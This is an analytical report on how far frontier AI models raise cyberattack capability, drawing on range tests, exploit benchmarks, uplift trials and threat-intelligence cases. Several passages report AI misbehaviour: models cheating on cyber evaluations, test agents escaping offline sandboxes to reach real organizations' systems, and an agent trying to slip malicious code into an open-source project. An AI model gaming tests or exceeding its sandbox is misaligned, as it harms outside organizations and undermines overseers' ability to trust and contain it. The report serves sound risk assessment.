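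Early warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the next two models it reported on beat both trends. Models also master new tests sooner. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

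## Tests on simulated networks and real targets

Zero Energy, which both OpenAI models solved, is a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent can safely attempt a whole attack chain. Attacking a range is more like a real intrusion than solving a puzzle is, because the agent has to move from machine to machine toward a distant goal. But a well-defended power company can be harder to attack than a range, for three largely separate reasons. Its software contains few easy flaws, its security staff respond to intruders, and its engineers have safety devices and often manual controls. Public tests show a good deal about how AI models do against the software, much less about how they would do against the staff, and almost nothing about how they would do against the equipment.

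### Small networks that nobody defends

UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network, as if someone had already broken in, and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An attempt ends once the agent has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

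No model finished the range until April 2026, when UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Later results come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (the American government's testing center), and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reprints UK AISI's findings.

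| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 |

Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish models with similar success rates. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent will succeed at least eight times in about one of every six sets of ten attempts, and UK AISI treats Opus 5 and the Mythos models as roughly equal on this range. The overall trend is still clear. Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average, and by July the strongest American models were reaching step 28 or 29.

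Kimi K3's single success may matter more than the difference between six successes and eight, because Moonshot AI, its Chinese developer, was about to release the model for anyone to download, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model before Kimi K3. Neither of those models finished the range, but the strongest models were still improving when they reached the token limit, so a larger token budget would probably raise the scores.

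UK AISI built its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. The imaginary freight company with the unpatched gateway had much the same problems. The institute concluded that Opus 5 is "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security" once it has access to them. For such companies, the objection that tests are weak evidence about real attacks is now much weaker.

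The range is still easier to attack than a real company of the same size in some ways. Its designers made sure that a complete route to the goal exists, whereas a real network may not have one. The agent also starts inside a target that somebody else has chosen and broken into. An agent that exploits a mistake in the test can earn the same score as one that carries out the attack, unless the testers notice. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

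The most important difference between simulated networks and real targets is that nobody responds to attacks on the simulated ones. In July the institute wrote that "there are no active defenders, and detections are recorded but not acted on". It had said in April that for this reason it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### When defenders respond

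A second range, Doing Life, tests basic security measures without any defenders. It resembles The Last Ones, but every machine runs antivirus software, and the network rejects older, less secure protocols and traffic without a cryptographic signature. By July 2026 no model had solved it, but Opus 5 had reached step 22 of 23, and two Mythos models had reached step 21. The measures delayed the agents but did not stop them early, so they offer a company limited protection on their own.

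Defenders who respond could make much more difference. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody who then shut the agent out. The chance of completing all the steps unnoticed would be:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

An agent that finished 80 percent of its attempts on the undefended range would then finish only about 16 percent. If the chance of an alert were 1 percent per step, the agent would finish about 58 percent. The result depends heavily on how often the agent triggers alerts, which the range does not measure. On a real network, a failed attempt also warns the victim, who may close the route before the agent tries again.

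Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, argue that tests of autonomous attacks should cover the whole attack chain and how the agent adapts to countermeasures. In their tests on Cybench puzzles, which covered models available by the end of January 2026, agents tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and seldom recovered from mistakes. Later results on The Last Ones suggest that models have since become much better at long tasks, but recovering from an error is easier when no opponent is exploiting it.

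A few tests now include some opposition. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark by the security company Irregular, simulates complete attacks based on real incidents. Its networks have simulated employees, some more careful about security than others, and monitoring that responds to the intruder. According to Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, Mythos 5 completed 47 percent of its attempts on nine of the challenges, Opus 5 34 percent, and Opus 4.8 24 percent. Epoch AI lists lower scores from Anthropic's earlier launch post, including 37 percent for Mythos 5, so the numbers may depend on which challenges the testers chose.

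Anthropic gives only overall solve rates, so it is hard to tell how many attempts failed because the monitoring stopped them and how many failed because the agent got lost. Automated monitoring is also a weaker defense than an experienced team that can investigate odd activity, change its plans and call for help.

Irregular tested stealth separately when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises, each covering one skill. The average success rate rose from 85 to 100 percent in vulnerability research and exploitation and from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion, which means avoiding detection. One comparison between two models cannot establish a trend, but the result is consistent with Joshua Saxe's remark about the models' lack of stealth and with the low scores of Google DeepMind's older model against hidden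 detection rules.

This may change if somebody trains a model specifically for stealth, which an intelligence service would have strong reasons to do. AI developers have good commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and finding flaws, and these skills carry over to hacking, but they have much less reason to teach a model to hide from security staff.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be true, because many well-protected systems are not fully hardened. OpenAI's description also concerns finding and exploiting flaws, not staying inside a company's network while its staff try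 to remove the intruder.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between two cyber tiers in its compliance framework. A model in the lower tier gives useful help with known techniques, but people still have to contribute to large operations. A model in the upper tier can run complete operations alone, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay in a system. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier. The company said it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", but that the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

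Much of the measurement objection still holds for an organization with good monitoring and people who respond to it. High scores on undefended ranges show that an agent can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it can do so while somebody tries to stop it. Agents score considerably lower on the tests that come closest to measuring this.

### Trials on live systems

Nobody has designed a route through a live network, so testing on one avoids one of the main weaknesses of a range. In late 2025, Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues compared AI agents with people on a university network of about 8,000 machines, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They tested six existing agents and ARTEMIS, their own system, which divides the work among several AI agents. The people were ten professional penetration testers, whom organizations pay to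 break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its reports were valid, which implies about two false positives. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The agents were good at searching systematically and following several leads at once, but they produced more false positives than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Several existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model again mattered a great deal.

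ARTEMIS is good evidence that agents can find weaknesses on a large, messy, real network. It is weaker evidence about hardened organizations. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity they would normally have stopped. A tester also gets credit for reporting a weakness, whereas an extortionist has to reach something valuable and damage or steal it. However, the models of late 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so a repeat would probably favor the agents more.

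UK AISI ran a similar test on its own systems. Over two weeks in 2026, its staff used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, which engineers use to test changes. They found and fixed several real problems. AISI specializes in AI and security and presumably has better defenses than most organizations, so the result suggests that such a search would find problems at all but a few companies. But the staff could give the models access and information that an outsider would first have to obtain, which helps explain why such tools are useful to defenders.

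The most striking evidence from real targets came from accidents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reviews two sets of disclosures from 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI cyber test had reached Hugging Face's production systems while trying to complete their task. Anthropic reported three incidents in which models that were supposed to be solving puzzles offline got onto the internet and accessed real organizations' systems. The review treats these accounts as preliminary because they come from organizations involved in the incidents. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents succeed only on simulated networks.

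These tests do not show that agents can reliably defeat alert defenders. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that, during another test, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer became suspicious and refused to approve it. The institute found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Careful reviewers can still stop an agent, but this one might have succeeded if a single reviewer had been careless.

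### Flaws in heavily reviewed software

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in web browsers and operating systems. These are difficult targets because experts have examined their code for years and removed most of the easy flaws. The claim did not extend to well-run organizations, which are difficult targets for different reasons, although even good security staff may not notice an intruder who uses a zero-day.

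Evidence from outside Anthropic supports much of the company's account. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not discover entirely new classes of flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

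These companies were partners in Anthropic's program, and the rise in recorded flaws also coincided with a large increase in spending, including Anthropic's commitment of up to $100 million in free use of its models. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. A direct comparison between models helps separate the effect of the model from that of the spending. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when the models could also read the source code.

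#### Could smaller models have found them?

The sharpest challenge came from AISLE, an AI security startup, which claimed that, when shown the relevant code, even some small, freely downloadable models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, attackers may have had much of this ability before Mythos Preview existed, and withholding that model from the public would achieve less.

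Recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, largely because of false positives. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, the small units of code that each do one job, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that examines every function might recognize nine of the ten flaws but also wrongly flag 1 percent of the sound functions. The share of its reports that are real would be:

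9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

People would have to check more than a hundred reports to find each real flaw. If the model wrongly flagged only one sound function in 10,000, it would produce about ten false positives, and nearly half its reports would identify real flaws. AISLE's claim is about the ability to recognize flaws, and it could be right even if the two models differed enormously in practical usefulness.

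Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is roughly that it produces fewer false positives and is better at assessing how severe a flaw is. One reason is its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. A small model with a good automatic way of checking its reports could make up some of the difference, and an attacker with plenty of computing power could run many copies in parallel. It is therefore uncertain how much Mythos Preview improved the ability to find flaws for anyone who was willing to spend enough on older models.

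Results from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, also support the skeptics. After its maintainers had checked the code with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and produced four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. The code may also have had few serious flaws left. Either way, the result is encouraging for defenders, because repeated searching seems to have left little for a stronger model to discover, though few projects have had so much attention.

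#### From a flaw to a working exploit

The dispute over finding flaws matters less for writing exploits, where the newest models are clearly ahead. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Anthropic's own tests, reported in its system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, show the same difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

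| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched open-source software: share of targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Patched open-source software: targets where the model took control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

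The first two rows come closest to an attack on hardened software, because the model received a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 5 and both Mythos models caused crashes about equally often, but the Mythos models took control in three to four times as many cases. Even Mythos 5.1 took control of only 17 of about 830 targets, or 2 percent. Anthropic had chosen targets on which crashes were known to be possible, so the crash rates would probably be lower for software in general.

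The Firefox results look much more alarming than they should. The model started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in a version of Firefox that Mozilla has since replaced. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would usually need another exploit to get past it.

A high success rate can also come from very few flaws. In a similar test, Mythos Preview achieved full control in 72.4 percent of its attempts, according to Anthropic's system card. When Anthropic removed the two flaws the model exploited most often, the rate fell to 4.4 percent. The 72.4 percent figure is relevant to how dangerous the browser was before the patches, because an attacker needs only one good flaw. The 4.4 percent figure is a better guide to how many other flaws the model could have used once Mozilla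 had fixed those two.

In the tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the engine's built-in protections were on, and the model received the patch that fixed each flaw. An attacker works under similar conditions when studying a new patch to exploit the flaw before users install it. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 54 percent of its attempts. On the same benchmark, UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models wrote full exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 wrote none. Downloadable models may therefore be further behind in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

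Years of expert review no longer give much assurance that a program has no flaws an AI model could find. For hardened software, the measurement objection now applies only to the steps after a flaw is found, because crashing a program is not the same as exploiting it, and an exploit for one component may not give control of the computer. None of these scores measures the ability to build the elite exploits that a large worm would need.

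### Industrial control systems

UK AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates the computers that control industrial equipment and the ordinary office network that an intruder would cross to reach them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the office network, so UK AISI noted that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of the model had completed the whole range in three of ten attempts.

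In July it was still the only model that had done so. Opus 5 captured at most three of the range's five flags, although it matched or beat Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Mythos 5 completed fewer steps than Opus 5 on average. Progress may therefore be less regular on industrial systems than on office networks. But the evidence comes from a handful of attempts on one industrial range, and UK AISI draws "no strong conclusion" about Opus 5's ability in such environments.

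Even a perfect score on a range would leave open the most important questions about an attack on a power grid or water system. As in a CTF, an attempt ends when the agent reaches a set goal, so the score does not show how quickly operators would recover. The simulated equipment may also differ from real equipment. A simulation with the wrong details could have hidden the address mistake that made part of the 2016 attack in Ukraine fail, or introduced a different mistake.

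A useful test would include real protective equipment and trained operators, and measure how long the service stayed off and whether anything broke. It would also need to cover more than one plant design, since manual fallback varies from plant to plant. Without such tests, the measurement objection and the objection that cyber harm is recoverable still largely hold for physical infrastructure. But they don't show that the infrastructure is safe, because nobody has shown that an agent's attack would fail.

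Smaller sites may be more vulnerable. A local water company can have an office network much like The Last Ones, with nobody monitoring it at night, so today's agents might well get through it. They would then face unfamiliar equipment and perhaps an operator who can close a valve by hand. If they succeeded, the damage would affect one town. To cause a catastrophe this way, an attacker would have to disrupt many such places at once or keep one large system from recovering.

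## What AI adds for attackers who already have tools

The objection that AI's marginal risk is low rests on comparisons with what attackers could already do. For example, a water company that nobody monitors at night was an easy target before any AI model could hack. If a gang could already have broken in with free software and a stolen password, a model that can also break in adds little, however well it scores on a cyber range.

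*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for making this comparison for models that anyone can download. The assessor first describes a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then estimates how much of that harm already happens without the model and how well existing defenses limit it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what the model adds beyond alternatives such as a search engine, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainty.

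How much AI adds depends heavily on what attackers could get without it. Suppose the gang that attacked the freight company had asked a model for an exploit for the gateway flaw. The model would have saved the gang an hour of searching if somebody had already posted a working exploit online, but it might have replaced weeks of work by a specialist if nobody had.

A small saving on each attack can still matter in total. For a given kind of attack:

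Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage

Marginal risk is the expected harm with an AI model minus the expected harm without it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model leads to 20 percent more attempts and raises the success rate to 11 percent, the expected harm rises to $132 million, even though each successful attack still causes $1 million of damage.

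### What attackers can already get

Hobbyists, at the bottom of the five-level scale, can download exploits that other people wrote and programs that scan for known flaws. Security professionals call attackers who depend on such code "script kiddies". RAND notes that these attackers used to be stuck if no skilled programmer had prepared code for the flaw they wanted to exploit. Now an AI agent can write and run that code for them.

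Professional criminals can buy most of what they lack. In his ChinaTalk interview, Saxe described a highly specialized industry. Some groups write ransomware and sell it to others that deploy it. Access brokers break into networks and sell the access to a group that specializes in taking over the rest of the network and demanding the ransom. The most advanced gangs work much like state hackers and sometimes use similar exploits. An AI model adds something for a gang like this only if it is cheaper, better or easier to get than what the gang's suppliers already offer.

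Few criminals can afford the best exploits. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a set of zero-days that could take over an iPhone. That is at least five times the budget of an operation at level 3, the level of a well-known criminal group. A model that could produce exploits of this quality would give such a group something it could not otherwise buy. However, most criminals do not need to break into the hardest targets, and a leak can make an expensive exploit free, as happened with EternalBlue.

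Large states stand to gain the fewest new abilities from AI. Saxe recalls an "archipelago" of small contractors that find flaws for the National Security Agency and the American military, and he puts American investment in cyberwar at more than $10 billion. Such a program could find flaws before AI, but AI may let it find them faster and pay contractors less.

The marginal-risk objection is harder to assess for people with little skill, because they have the most to gain from a model but may not know how to use it.

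### Trials of people with and without AI

The best way to measure uplift is to give similar people the same hacking tasks, let some of them use AI, and compare the results. Meta ran an early version for *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), the safety tests it published with its Llama 3 models. Sixty-two employees, half of them with experience in offensive security, tried one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a similar one in which they could also use Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6 percent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the model in the second challenge, so practice from the first may explain some of the novices' gain.

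Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. UK AISI commissioned the study from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and more technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains involving network operations, taking over an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

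Access to AI made little clear difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimated effects of AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A non-significant result does not show that uplift was zero. If each group had 40 novices, and 30 percent completed the easiest chain without AI and 48 percent with it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. Groups of that size would be too small to distinguish a useless tool from one that more than doubled the number of successful novices. Results on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because when almost nobody succeeds, a tool that doubles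 the chance of success adds very few completions.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue than by improving their work at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused, and 40 percent of them had to follow up three or more times.

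Some evidence suggests instead that AI helps experts more than novices. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, by Help Net Security, describes the contest as possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But teams chose whether to register as human-only or AI-assisted, so the elite teams that used AI may have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it has some interest in the conclusion that skilled people remain essential.

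*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests why experts might gain more from AI. At an in-person contest, experts gave the AI more detailed instructions and got better results, while novices wrote poor instructions that led to errors and failed tasks.

| Study | Who took part | How people got AI | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberSecEval 3* | 62 Meta employees | Everyone, in the second challenge | 22% more phases | 6% fewer phases |
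| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, few or no experts | Random assignment | +18 points on the easiest chain | +5 points on the easiest chain |
| Hack The Box contest | 1,078 teams | Teams' own choice | Worse results | Up to 4.1 times the output |

The results may be compatible. A chatbot can teach a beginner the first steps, which an expert already knows. On a hard problem, an expert can give an agent a sensible plan and notice when the agent goes wrong, which a beginner cannot do. If so, who gains most depends on how hard the task is and how much direction the model needs.

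Models soon needed much less direction. A month after publishing the trial, RAND reported that researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody in the trial had managed in eight hours with a chatbot. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a program froze.

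The follow-up makes the earlier trial a poor guide to what novices can do now, but it does not replace that trial, because it had no novices or comparison group and the researchers supplied the targets. RAND infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same, which is reasonable for these puzzles. The inference is weaker for crime, in which a beginner also has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and collect the money.

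### Why phishing did not surge after ChatGPT

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or run malware. It was one of the first kinds of attack that researchers expected language models to increase, because such models are best at writing fluent messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for an increase following the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, then stable numbers.

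The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. A phishing campaign also needs web addresses, servers and a way to turn stolen passwords into money, none of which a chatbot supplies by writing better emails.

Fluent writing might not help scammers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose. A crude message puts off careful readers, who would waste the scammer's time by replying and probably never pay. Studies of how convincing AI-written emails are may therefore have measured the wrong skill, at least for this kind of scam.

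Criminals may also be slow to adopt new tools. Saxe told ChinaTalk that there is no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. He says that attackers now routinely use AI to translate and polish their messages, but that the badly written ones already got enough clicks. In his reading, FBI data show only small additional losses from AI so far. Losses will rise later if slow adoption is the main explanation, but better writing will not raise them if poor writing never limited the attacks.

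Newer data still show no surge in phishing. The FBI counted about 193,000 complaints of phishing and related deception in 2024, down from about 299,000 in 2023. Complaints are an imperfect measure because people report only messages they recognize as fraudulent, and better writing could make those messages harder to recognize. Anthropic's investigators also found that phishing made up a slightly smaller share of the malicious activity on the company's models in early 2026 than in mid-2025.

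Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of the breaches in its yearly study began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was a more common way in than stolen passwords. Verizon says that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours of disclosure, where they once took months. But the breaches happened in 2025, before the strongest current models, and the ranking alone does not show that AI caused the change.

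The figures partly conflict with Saxe's view that deception accounts for the largest share of break-ins. The difference may come from how break-ins are classified, since many stolen passwords come from phishing. The figures fit better with his broader claim that attackers mostly use deception and publicly known flaws, and seldom need zero-days.

### What threat-intelligence teams saw in 2026

AI companies can directly observe attackers who use their models. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers "novel offensive capabilities". Its 2026 report with the same title described attackers who typically combined AI with older tools and sometimes used several companies' models in one operation.

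The most systematic numbers come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 actions by attack technique.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
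| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. The share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, as more people asked for help with live intrusions. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. The ratings reflect overall concern about a case, combining the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so they don't measure how much damage AI added.

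Few of the techniques were new. Verizon analyzed some of this data with Anthropic, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This supports OpenAI's remark about novelty, but the marginal risk can be high even when novelty is low, because a gang that uses an old technique on three times as many companies does more harm.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI supplying something scarcer than the tools attackers already have. Criminals had a zero-day exploit that they planned to use against many targets at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular program for managing computers. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code was full of textbook-style explanations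 and included an invented severity score. Google told the program's maker, and this may have prevented the attack. The exploit was far from elite, since it still required a valid password.

State-backed groups also used AI for this kind of work. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. But the most common uses were research and troubleshooting, much as they are for ordinary customers.

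Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labor and tools between state operations and individuals. In one case, a Chinese-speaking group in Hunan that included two undergraduates used AI agents to examine the software of network devices around the clock. The agents reported more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The group targeted about fifty organizations, stole student data from an education company and gained access to a retailer's live systems.

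In another case, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. The exploit worked on at least four websites, and the attacker copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Backups are one of the main reasons to think cyber harm is recoverable, but the attacker tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have reinfected the system.

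Skilled attackers used AI mainly to save labor. In one operation, which Anthropic links to a well-known Russian espionage group, AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

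These cases are better evidence that attackers find AI useful than of how much harm it added. Anthropic says they are its most notable cases, not typical ones. It also says that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is its investigators' judgment, made without a comparison group. The judgment is most convincing for the lone hacktivist and less convincing for the Russian group and ShinyHunters, which had run large operations before. Even the Hunan students were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations.

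The cases weaken Saxe's claim that attackers are not relying on AI to find new flaws, though he is probably right about most attacks. By September 2026, Google and Anthropic had between them described a criminal group, a student team and a hacktivist who had all apparently used AI to find or exploit previously unknown flaws.

### The US hold on new models

In June 2026 the American government issued an order based on the opposite view of marginal risk from Saxe's. Anthropic had already voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from the public, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) noted in April. The order concerned two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which was already on general sale, has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards.

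On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

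The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument, saying that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, and its argument did not cover that case.

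The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it relaxed the controls on both models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release.

OpenAI's case was milder. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the group included around 20 companies, all approved by the government. Holmberg reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) that the White House then cleared a general release for July 9, less than two weeks after the preview began.

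Saxe told ChinaTalk that the government had "blocked" both companies' models because they scored above a threshold in tests of hacking ability. That roughly describes the effect, but the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw models already in use, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request. His main criticism is that officials should have looked at how people use such models. He thinks a faster release would have done more good than harm because he believes AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

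OpenAI also objected that the process kept its best tools from defenders. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warning that the restrictions departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

According to Holmberg, officials worried especially about foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China. The marginal-risk objection implies that these attackers have the least to gain, though even they could save labor. The case for a hold is stronger when the attackers are less capable states and criminals, because defenders with early access can find and patch flaws before these attackers get the same model. This favors staged access like OpenAI's over a complete shutdown, which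 also takes the model away from defenders.

Saxe's evidence is also limited because it describes what attackers did when few of them could use the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models through August, but it can't tell whether attackers had no use for the models or the safeguards kept them out. Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they probably had little effect on anyone's security.

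### Cheaper labor and open-weight models

People can accept most of the low-marginal-risk objection's claims about the largest states and still reject the objection. Saxe himself expects weaker state programs to gain more, because they can use agents instead of operators who take a decade to train. The Hunan group's work suggests how this might happen. A few students ran several lines of research at once, which would normally have needed a larger team.

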